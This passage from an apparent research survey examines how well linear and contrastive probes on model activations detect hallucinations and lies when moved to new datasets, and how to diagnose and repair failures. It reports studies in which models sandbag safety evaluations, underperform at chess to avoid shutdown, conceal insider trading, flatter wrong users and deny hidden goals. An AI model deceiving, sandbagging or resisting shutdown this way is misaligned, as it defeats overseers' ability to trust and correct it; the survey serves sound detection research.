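Changing the language is harder. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained a small neural network on summary features, mainly how much the activations and attention patterns change from layer to layer. They used TruthfulQA in English, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset. These are the AUROCs averaged over six language models:

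| Trained on | English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.650 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.584 | 0.745 | 0.699 |
| HalluScore | 0.588 | 0.676 | 0.681 |

Translating the same questions lowered AUROC more than switching between the two Arabic datasets did. The researchers also rescaled the test features using the unlabelled test data, which gave the detector some help with the new language.

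Transfer varied widely between language models, which the averages don't show. When trained on English and tested on Arabic TruthfulQA, the detector scored 0.780 on Phi-4-mini, as good as one trained on Arabic. On SILMA-9B it scored 0.433, so it tended to rank truthful answers as more likely to be hallucinated than hallucinated ones. The training method was the same in both cases, so when a contrastive detector transfers well on one language model, the reason may be the model rather than the method.

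The HalluScore results are also less certain than they look, because nearly all the answers are hallucinated. For Phi-4-mini, the reported F1 is 97.77%. If 197 of the 206 test answers were hallucinated, a detector that labeled every answer as hallucinated would get exactly that score, and the AUROC for Phi-4-mini would depend on only nine truthful answers. Alansari and colleagues list contrastive detectors among the designs they left for future work.

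### Probes for invented names and dates

The strongest transfer results come from plain linear probes trained on better data. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had language models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web to check each entity in the answers, such as a name, date or citation. They trained the probes to score every token, using cross-entropy and an extra loss term that depends only on the highest-scoring token in each entity.

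The researchers also trained LoRA probes, which make small changes to the language model's weights so that its activations become easier to classify. The results on Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Test data | AUROC, linear | AUROC, LoRA | Hallucinations caught at 10% FPR, linear | Hallucinations caught at 10% FPR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, similar to training | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5% | 72.3% |
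| HealthBench, medical questions | 0.873 | 0.906 | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 0.864 | 0.875 | 68.8% | 64.8% |

The linear probe lost almost no performance on HealthBench and MATH, although neither was in the probes' training data. The MATH result is more surprising, because a wrong solution usually contains no invented name or date. At a 10% false positive rate, the probes still missed about a third of the errors. Noisy labels may explain some of these misses. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

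The format of the training data mattered more than the subject. Linear probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. In the other direction, the gap was less than 0.05. Most of the hallucination detectors described above learned from short answers, so their scores may overstate how well they work on the long answers people usually ask for.

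Obeso and colleagues also report that a probe trained on one language model can detect hallucinations in another model's answers. They trained a LoRA probe for each of five models and had each model read the others' answers. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's score on its own model's answers. Gupta and Buscaldi used the same observer setup, in which a second model reads the text. The result shows that much of the evidence of a hallucination is available to a model that didn't write the answer. It doesn't show that a probe's weights would work on another model's activations, because each probe stayed attached to the model it was trained on. Larger models worked better as observers, and hallucinations in their own answers were harder to detect.

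### Why simple probes do so well

This evidence does not yet justify using a contrastive step for hallucination detection. In the two experiments that kept the encoder the same, the step raised recall by 0.03 in one and F1 by at most 2.7 points in the other, both within a single dataset. Meanwhile, a linear probe trained with a cross-entropy loss maintained its AUROC on unfamiliar medical and mathematical questions.

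Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) offer one explanation in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. Using paired examples from three datasets and three models with about 7 billion parameters each, they found that the activations of hallucinated and correct answers differed mainly by a constant shift in one direction. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve detectors with more complex designs.

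A score along one direction still did worse than a classifier that used every dimension. But linear discriminant analysis, which uses only the class averages and one shared estimate of the spread around them, closed about 73% of that gap. Most of the more complex classifier's advantage therefore came from weighting the dimensions properly, which a linear probe can do. If two classes have the same shape and differ only in their averages, a nonlinear projection separates them no better than a linear one.

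Lee and colleagues limit their claim to paired examples in a controlled setting. The shift could point in a different direction on another dataset, as Marks and Tegmark's truth directions did when the form of the statement changed. A probe fitted to one dataset would then fail on the other, even if it worked well on the first.

Training on more varied data seems to be the best way so far to improve transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that adding different datasets significantly improved their truthfulness probes in every scenario they tested, while the number of examples mattered less. A linear probe can use varied data as it is. A contrastive loss could also use it through crossed pairs, but none of the four methods above does this.

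## Transfer results for deception and lying

Nobody appears to have published a lie detector trained with a contrastive loss on activations, or tested one on new kinds of lie. Most of the evidence on transfer comes from linear probes fitted to contrast pairs, and some comes from language models fine-tuned to recognise lies. This evidence is still relevant because it shows which failures a contrastive loss would have to fix.

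### Apollo Research's probes

The most encouraging early result came from the safety organisation Apollo Research. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two datasets. One contained instruction pairs like the Pluto example, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. Bajwa and Poesio explain that the difference within an instruction pair is supposed to represent the model's intent to finish the fact deceptively.

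Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

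Ordinary chats are also an easy source of honest examples, but they don't show how often the probe would flag an honest reply from a model under pressure to lie, like the truthful Boeing spokesperson in Natarajan and colleagues' tests.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a successful reproduction on the role-playing data, using logistic regression at layer 22 of Llama's 80 layers. For other models, the researchers tried many layers and instructions before settling on layer 47 for Qwen3 32B and layer 20 for Qwen3 VL 8B, each with its own instruction pair.

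### The same test data on smaller models

A 2026 test on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, had much worse results. It used the responses Apollo released for role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. For each model, a probe was trained on each dataset and tested on the other two, for a total of 30 transfers. Mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 within a dataset but 0.468 across datasets.

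Transfer was worst from role-playing to sandbagging, where all five models scored between 0.157 and 0.273. The other 25 results still average only about 0.52.

The two tests differ in at least three ways:

- **Training data.** Apollo's instruction pairs keep the reply the same in both classes. The later test trained on Apollo's test sets instead, where honest and deceptive replies can differ in style or format. Even the 1-billion-parameter model scored at least 0.99 within the sandbagging data, which suggests an easy shortcut.
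- **Who wrote the replies.** Apollo's probes read the activations of the model that had lied. The smaller models only read text that the 70-billion-parameter Llama had written.
- **Model size.** Smaller models may represent deception less clearly. *Caught in the Act* (2025) reports that probes performed at chance on 1.5-billion-parameter models and better on larger ones.

A third experiment helps to separate these explanations. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama as Apollo and mostly its own lies, from a benchmark called Liars' Bench. They trained a probe on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five:

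| | Apollo's probes | Five smaller models | Llama-3.3-70B on Liars' Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Instruction pairs or role-playing | One of three test sets | One of six datasets |
| Model that wrote the replies | The probed model | Llama-3.3-70B | Mostly the probed model |
| AUROC within a dataset | – | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.983 |
| AUROC on other datasets | 0.96 to 0.999 | 0.468 | 0.732 |

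Transfer was better than on the smaller models, but AUROC still fell by 0.25, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance. Model size and authorship therefore can't explain all of the failure, though they may explain some of it.

Results also depend on which lies are tested, and a probe that does very well on Apollo's scenarios can still miss other lies by the same model. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instruction pairs similar to Apollo's, and its mean AUROC on five Liars' Bench datasets was 0.778 at the middle layer. The benchmark's own version of the probe scored 0.682 using activations from layer 20, which is close to the layer in the Apollo reproduction.

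*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) recovered much of the lost performance by restricting a probe to a few well-chosen directions, so the activations may contain a signal that transfers better.

### What a score below chance means

A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 ranks an honest reply above a deceptive one 80% of the time, so it has found a feature that separates the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions. For example, a character who lies might put effort into inventing a convincing story, while a model that sandbags might put less effort into a question than an honest model would. A probe that had learned to detect effort would then rank role-played lies above honest replies, but sandbagged answers below them.

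Reversing the score would turn AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 into 0.727 to 0.843, but a developer would need labelled lies from the new dataset to know that the score needs reversing. Without them, an inverted detector is worse than chance, because it tends to flag honest replies and miss lies. Averaging can also hide the inversion, since two transfers with AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5, the same as two probes that detect nothing.

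A contrastive loss doesn't prevent inversion by itself. If training collapses each class to a point, the detector also scores along one direction, and a cue that changes sign will reverse its ranking. Crossed pairs would help if the training data included both kinds of lie, because a projection that relied on effort would separate role-played lies from sandbagging, which the loss penalizes. Logistic regression trained on both datasets would also learn not to rely on effort.

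Inversion can also depend on the layer. In one Liars' Bench dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does know. On this dataset, the probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

Even the higher score is weak evidence that the probe detects lying. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the dataset along 1,000 random directions, and the top 2.5% of those exceeded an AUROC of 0.926. Nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest replies aren't, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies.

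Al Zami and colleagues removed the wording cue by keeping only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. The probe scored 0.779, just above 0.733, the 97.5th percentile for random directions. This is better evidence that the probe detects something beyond the wording, although the lies and honest replies still answer different questions.

### Models fine-tuned to detect their own lies

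In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested a much more flexible detector than a linear probe, which may be too simple to learn what different lies have in common. They elicited lies from open models in 12 settings. Some models played chess badly to avoid a threatened shutdown, some agreed with users who were wrong, and others followed a hidden hint and then invented a different reason for their answer.

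One study fine-tuned Gemma-3 models with LoRA and a cross-entropy loss to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied. Each detector was trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but reached only between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the original model. Longer training didn't close the gap.

Detectors transferred between tasks that were superficially similar. A detector trained on models that denied having an ability involving ASCII text also worked on chess sandbagging; in both cases, the model pretends to be less capable than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-playing, and detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never detected sandbagging.

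This result makes it seem less likely that a more flexible detector will find a general signal. LoRA is more flexible than a contrastive projection because it can change how the model represents a lie, while a projection can only transform frozen activations. But a contrastive loss could still help, since Hopkins and colleagues didn't train with positive pairs made of different types of lie.

The choice of question may also have limited the detectors' performance. A model that followed a hidden hint may have no access to the real cause of its answer, in which case training cannot teach it to report that cause. Before fine-tuning, models did better when asked whether another AI had lied. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, so a large model reading the text can outperform a specialised detector.

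### Aletheia's Quest

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a competition held in July, tested lie detectors on data that the competitors hadn't seen. It ranked detectors by their mean AUROC across held-out datasets, so an entry had to work on several kinds of lie and several models, some of which had been fine-tuned to lie.

The research group EleutherAI led the competition for most of the month and later described its methods. It trained more than ten linear probes, mostly from differences in means. The probes typically did well on the development data but fell towards or below chance on the leaderboard. After the competition, the group retested five of them on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on at least one dataset but scored below chance on another because its predictions were inverted. The group did not mention any detector trained with a contrastive loss.

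These are the AUROCs on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, averaged over three model families:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' mean probe | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| Organisers' follow-up probe | 0.740 | 0.523 |
| Organisers' judge model, reading text | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI, text and model internals | 0.987 | 0.903 |

Most of EleutherAI's performance came from a small judge model. It first answered the user's question itself, then broke the suspect reply into factual claims and checked them. The version with access to the suspect model's internals added a single linear probe and that model's own verdict on the transcript.

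That probe contrasted replies in which a model obeyed an instruction to lie with replies in which a model was also told to lie but stayed honest. The instruction therefore couldn't reveal the label, whereas it can in the Pluto pairs. EleutherAI still trusted the probe only when the transcript included tool use and the judge found no factual claims to check.

EleutherAI's experiments also suggest that, even when every reply uses the same words, a probe could respond to how well known the answer is rather than to whether the reply is a lie. The researchers paired 120 trivia questions with the same denial of knowledge, which was a lie for the 60 questions that the suspect model could answer. Judge models separated the lies from the honest denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, but whether the judge itself could answer the question predicted the label better, at about 0.82.

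Al Zami and colleagues used a linear probe, logistic regression trained on instruction pairs, to score eight of the ten held-out datasets in the final test. Its mean AUROC was 0.784, which would have placed it fifth among the 30 published entries. The comparison isn't exact, because it is unclear whether the official system applied the fine-tuning when running some of the fine-tuned models. The winning entry among those with access to model internals asked the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

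### Signals that carry across topics

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports nearly perfect transfer for four of five models. The study fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes trained to distinguish the two versions' activations on TruthfulQA scored at least 0.9997. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects such as biology and philosophy, the same probes scored above 0.99 for four models and 0.91 for the smallest.

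The probe clearly transfers across subjects, but it may not be detecting dishonesty. Each class comes from a different fine-tuned model, so a probe can succeed by distinguishing the models. Zolfaghari tested this by fine-tuning two control versions on data unrelated to honesty, and a probe also distinguished them almost perfectly.

The direction that separated the controls was nearly perpendicular to the dishonesty direction, which is some evidence that the signals are distinct. But any two fine-tuned models could differ in their own way, so the dishonesty direction may still partly reflect differences specific to one pair of models.

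When Zolfaghari paraphrased the TruthfulQA questions, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. This suggests that the probes depended on the original wording, but that is hard to reconcile with their success on MMLU, whose questions are also worded differently. The paraphrase test may have used model versions fine-tuned with different settings, which could explain some of the drop.

Zolfaghari calls the behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" and doesn't claim that the models knew the right answers. Even a perfect score here would show only that probes can detect training on wrong answers, which is easier than detecting a model that conceals what it knows.

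*Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for all six transfers between lies about geography, science and history, on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. All the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Both studies changed the topic but kept the same method of producing falsehoods. The failures on Apollo's and Hopkins's data came when the type of lie changed.

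### Broader training data

The strongest evidence for transfer across types of lie comes from probes trained on many of them. *Telling FIBS* describes a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most of them end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends on whether the reply to that question is true:

| First reply | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
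|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Lie |
| Deceptive | Yes | Lie |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the first reply nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own, so a detector has to combine the two. Balancing the data this way follows the same idea as crossing datasets in contrastive pairs, but needs no contrastive loss.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 when tested on agents that secretly pursued a second task while doing the one they had been given. Performance improved with more training data and had not levelled off at the full training set. Linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of more complex designs on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where combining information across tokens and layers raised AUROC from 0.89 to 0.98.

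The probes also detected some lies that a reader couldn't identify from the text alone. Two fine-tuned models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had it, and a probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. However, across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.908, about the same as the 0.913 from asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

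Training on more varied data doesn't improve transfer in every study. Al Zami and colleagues raised mean transfer AUROC on Llama from 0.732 to 0.850 by training on all the other datasets together. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets didn't improve transfer, and that most of the gain came from the first 400 examples. Their study used far fewer sources and noisier labels, and fine-tuned the model instead of training a probe, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

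Al Zami and colleagues also built a detector without any labelled lies. They had the model play honest and deceptive characters, then used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the detector's direction. This direction had a mean transfer AUROC of 0.916 on Llama, and on Mistral and Gemma it also beat probes trained on a single dataset. On Qwen it scored 0.453, below the single-dataset probes' 0.559, and it reached only 0.469 after the researchers got Qwen to stay in character more often.

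### Why deception is hard to label

Some of these failures may come from incorrect labels. You can usually tell from its text whether a request is harmful, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Aletheia's Quest counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said without pressure to lie.

This definition doesn't require an intent to mislead. In EleutherAI's example, a model says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. The reply counts as a lie, although it wouldn't deceive anyone reading it.

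Hopkins and colleagues asked models each question neutrally and then under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information, it changed about 25% of the labels. Some models had given a different answer by chance. Others were playing a role, such as a company spokesperson who blames a product recall on faulty packaging, and may not have represented the statement as their own lie.

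UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that existing models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so a detector that fails to flag such a model may be right. In *Telling FIBS*, one model had learned to underperform on mathematics and deny it, and the probe scored 0.63 on its denials. The score rose to 0.93 after the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, perhaps because the model hadn't believed until then that it had the goal of underperforming.

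*Telling FIBS* avoids most of this uncertainty in its training data by using statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong. However, a careful reader could spot nearly all of the training lies, so the probes can detect hidden beliefs only if they transfer to lies that such a reader would miss.

Label errors would matter even more for a contrastive loss. If GPT-5's revisions were correct and the errors fell at random, the original labels from Hopkins and colleagues would have mislabeled 37.5% of the training pairs. Role-playing also makes it unclear which examples should form positive pairs. If a model doesn't represent a character's false statement as a lie, pairing it with a real lie would train the projection to ignore the difference the detector needs.

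## Finding why a detector fails on new data and repairing it

A new threshold can fix a detector that still ranks inputs correctly, but not one that ranks them at random or backwards. A developer needs labelled examples of the new data to tell these failures apart, and fifty of each class are enough for a rough diagnosis. With that many, a detector that ranks inputs at random would have an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples, so a result of 0.2 or 0.8 is unlikely to be chance.

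### The order of diagnosis

AUROC comes first, because accuracy and F1 also depend on the threshold.

| Result on the new data | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC holds, but errors rise | The scores have moved relative to the threshold | Set a new threshold |
| AUROC is near 0.5 | The activations lack the signal, or the detector never learned it | Train a new probe on the new data to find out which |
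| AUROC is well below 0.5 | The learned feature now points to the opposite class | Look for a property that differs between the old and new data |
| Results change a lot between seeds | The projection is unstable | Compare with a linear probe |

An AUROC near 0.5 is the most ambiguous result. To interpret it, the developer can train a fresh linear probe on part of the new data and test it on the rest. If that probe also fails, the developer can try a different layer, token or model. If it succeeds, the activations did separate the classes and the original detector had learned something else. Yoo and Skapars ran this check on Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe for role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, while one trained on sandbagging reached 0.869. The second figure may overstate how well a probe can detect deception itself, because a probe trained on the new dataset can also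 use that dataset's shortcuts.

One training run can't show whether a projection is unstable. The RCS detectors that Azov and colleagues trained on Gemma-3 ranged from excellent to nearly useless on text, depending only on the seed. Averaging the scores of several projections might help, but Azov and colleagues evaluated each projection separately.

Two further checks help to locate the fault. The first is to train a classifier on the projected vectors to predict which dataset each example came from. The developer does this separately within each class, because a good detector will separate a harmless dataset from a harmful one anyway. If the classifier does well, the projection has kept information about the source, but this doesn't prove that the detector relies on it. The second check is therefore to see whether harmless examples from one source consistently score higher than those from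 another.

The other check is to train a linear probe on the same data and activations as the contrastive detector, then test both on the new data. If the probe works and the detector doesn't, the detector's projection has discarded something useful or fitted the training data too closely. If both fail, the problem is probably in the training data or the activations, and a different loss is unlikely to fix it.

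### How a truth probe reverses on negated statements

In the best-understood reversal, probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", can fail on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), traced this to a two-dimensional subspace of the activations, where true and false affirmative statements separate along one direction and true and false negated statements along another.

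Two axes describe the plane. On the general axis, true statements lie on the positive side and false ones on the negative side, whatever the wording. On the polarity-dependent axis, affirmative statements follow the same rule but negated statements follow the opposite one. With made-up coordinates, the four kinds of statement look like this:

```
                    polarity-dependent axis
                               |
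      false, negated  o     +2 |        x  true, affirmative
                               |
             ------------------+------------------  general axis
                     -1        |       +1
                               |
  false, affirmative  o     -2 |        x  true, negated
```

Suppose a developer trains a difference-in-means probe on the affirmative statements only. The average true statement is at (1, 2) and the average false one at (−1, −2), so the probe's direction is (2, 4). Its score is twice the general coordinate plus four times the polarity-dependent one:

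| Statement | Coordinates | Score, trained on affirmative only | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The affirmative-only probe has an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. Its AUROC on both kinds together is 0.75, which looks like mediocre transfer even though the probe's ranking is completely reversed on half the data. This is a good reason to compute AUROC separately for each kind of input.

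The affirmative training data couldn't have exposed the problem because all its examples lie on one line through the origin. Both axes therefore predict the label perfectly, and a contrastive loss can't distinguish them either. Adding negated statements fixes the probe. The average true statement is then at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0), so the probe no longer uses the polarity-dependent axis. Crossed positive pairs should fix a contrastive projection in the same way.

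*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out Bürger and colleagues' own training procedure in steps:

1. Subtract the average activation from every example.
2. Fit a truth direction by least squares, using the true and false labels.
3. Fit a polarity direction by logistic regression, using labels for affirmative and negated statements.
4. Project each activation onto the two directions and train a final logistic regression on the resulting two numbers.

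The last step lets the classifier use a different cut-off for negated statements. Bürger and colleagues report 93.8% accuracy on lies that a language model told in 52 realistic scenarios. This counts as transfer because the method uses no labels from those scenarios, though it does need polarity labels for its training statements.

### Why the layer changes the result

The ranking reverses in the example because the polarity-dependent coordinate is larger than the general one. If both were 1, the affirmative-only probe would give every negated statement a score of zero, for an AUROC of 0.5. If the general coordinate were larger, the probe would rank negated statements correctly.

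In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found all three conditions at different depths. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. Variance grows with the square of distance, so the coordinates are in a ratio of about two to one, as in the diagram. Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUROC near zero on negated ones.

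At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 33%. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the affirmative-only probe also worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Moving the detector to a deeper layer may be enough to fix this reversal. Developers can't choose the layer by looking for near-perfect scores on the training task, because the early layers had those too.

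### Other limits of truth directions

Some failures remain at later layers. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations contained a usable signal that the first probe missed. In arithmetic with several operations, the activations for correct and incorrect equations overlapped much more, so the signal seemed weak. Harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the difference.

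Changing the prompt can also change the direction a detector needs. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the best truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. But the question improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, it raised the score of a probe trained on one-step sums from 0.96 to 1.0 on the simple factual tasks. To get this benefit, a developer has to use the same template in training and deployment. All four models in these experiments had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

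Added context can change both the direction and the scale of the signal. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the vectors separating true from false statements with and without context. They were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Context also usually made the vector longer, which moves true and false statements further apart. If only the length changed, a probe would still rank statements in the same order, but its old threshold could be wrong.

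Several studies before 2026 had concluded from failed transfer that language models represent truth separately for each task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that this doesn't follow, because a probe fitted to one dataset may mix general features with specific ones. On Llama-3.3-70B, they tested definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

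- In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user.
- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks for a dishonest person's statements, so a true statement defies the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. This may be partly because the examples labelled as lies in the training data are true statements. An AUROC below 0.5 can therefore mean that the probe is detecting the same feature in both datasets but the labels are reversed. The developer should check what each dataset counts as a positive example before trying to repair the detector.

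Ying and colleagues also found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, made sycophantic lies harder to detect with other truth probes. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 after it. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

### Comparing two probe directions

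It is tempting to diagnose a failure by measuring the angle between the old probe and one trained on the new data. Ordinary cosine similarity can mislead, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Ying and colleagues instead weight the comparison by the covariance of the new data, Σ:

similarity = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √[(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁)(*w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)]

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, which makes them seem nearly opposite. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because the second coordinate hardly affects either score.

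This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit isn't very surprising, because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, and a probe whose scores closely track those of an accurate probe should also classify well. The measure is useful for explaining a failure, but using it to predict one requires labelled examples of the new data to train the second probe.

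### Which repairs count as transfer

Repairing a detector with labels from the new task is adaptation. This may be the right choice for a deployed system, but the repaired detector's score on that task no longer measures transfer.

| Repair | What it needs from the new task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set a new threshold | Harmless examples, or traffic with very few attacks | Adapted threshold, transferred ranking |
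| Reverse the score | Labelled examples of both classes | Adaptation |
| Add a few examples of a new attack | Labelled attacks | Adaptation |
| Train on many other datasets | Nothing | Transfer |
| Include the new dataset in training | Labelled examples of both classes | Adaptation |
| Choose components by their AUROC on the new task | Labelled examples of both classes | Adaptation |
| Choose components from descriptions of the training data | Nothing | Transfer |

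The developer should test an adapted detector on examples that were not used in the repair. They need another dataset to find out whether the repair helps more widely.

### Setting a new threshold

The Gemma-4 result described earlier was part of a wider test of this repair. Azov and colleagues chose one SALLIE configuration for text and one for images, using Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, then reset only the threshold for each model:

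| Model and input | Shared threshold | New threshold | F1, shared | F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, text | 0.70 | 0.589 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4, images | 0.90 | 0.613 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.70 | 0.688 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.90 | 0.682 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3, text | 0.70 | 0.608 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.90 | 0.899 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.70 | 0.973 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
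| SmolVLM2, images | 0.90 | 0.920 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

On Gemma-4 with images, the detector missed only 3.6% of attacks at the new threshold, with an FPR of 0.7%. On text, it still missed 33% and had an FPR of 2.3%, well above the 0.1% limit on the validation data. The higher F1 therefore doesn't mean the text detector was ready to use.

On Gemma-3 with images, the threshold hardly moved, so the repair changed nothing. Also changing the layers and other settings raised F1 to 0.83. SmolVLM2 did worse on both images and text. For text, no threshold met the limit on false positives, and the one with the fewest false positives in validation missed 81% of the test attacks. The earlier F1 of 0.68 isn't evidence of a good detector either, since flagging every text in this test set would give 0.75.

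Azov and colleagues didn't need new labels when they moved to Gemma-4, because they could reuse their labelled data. When the inputs change instead of the model, the developer needs harmless examples from the new source. Unlabelled traffic can substitute if attacks are rare. For example, if a million messages contain 100 attacks, a threshold that flags the 1,000 highest-scoring messages gives a false positive rate of at most about 0.1%, whether or not the detector catches the attacks. The developer will need to check the threshold again when the traffic changes.

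### Adding a few examples of a new attack

Changing the threshold can't help much when a detector scores a new attack as harmless. RCS had this problem with multi-turn attacks, catching only 11.2% of them. Hua and colleagues added 0 to 50 examples from SafeMTData, a collection of these attacks, and tested on 100 others. With 5 to 10 examples, detection improved dramatically on both LLaVA and Qwen, while performance on the original data remained reliable.

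This repair is practical and takes little effort, but it shows only that RCS adapts quickly, not that it transfers to new attacks. The added attacks and the test attacks came from the same collection, so the detector could have learned that collection's style. Testing it on harmless multi-turn conversations would show whether it had begun to flag the multi-turn format itself.

The contrastive projection may explain some of the improvement. KCD scores an input using its distance to the 50th-nearest malicious example, so adding five examples can at most reduce that distance to what was previously the distance to the 45th-nearest. Most of KCD's gain must therefore have come from retraining the projection or resetting the threshold. Hua and colleagues again don't compare this with cross-entropy training or a linear probe.

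The paper offers a theoretical explanation for the MCD rule, which fits a Gaussian cluster to each dataset. If the new attacks vary along only *r* directions, the number of examples needed for an accurate score grows in proportion to *r* + 1. For *r* = 2, the formula gives about 44 times an unknown constant, which has to be between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 to match the 5 to 15 examples at which performance levelled off. The formula suggests why simple clusters need few examples, but it didn't predict how many because the constant is unknown.

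### Training on many datasets

Training on broader data can prevent a failure without labels from the new task. Liu and colleagues first trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA alone, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. The probe's accuracy was 82% on held-out TruthfulQA questions and 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave about 63% accuracy on both.

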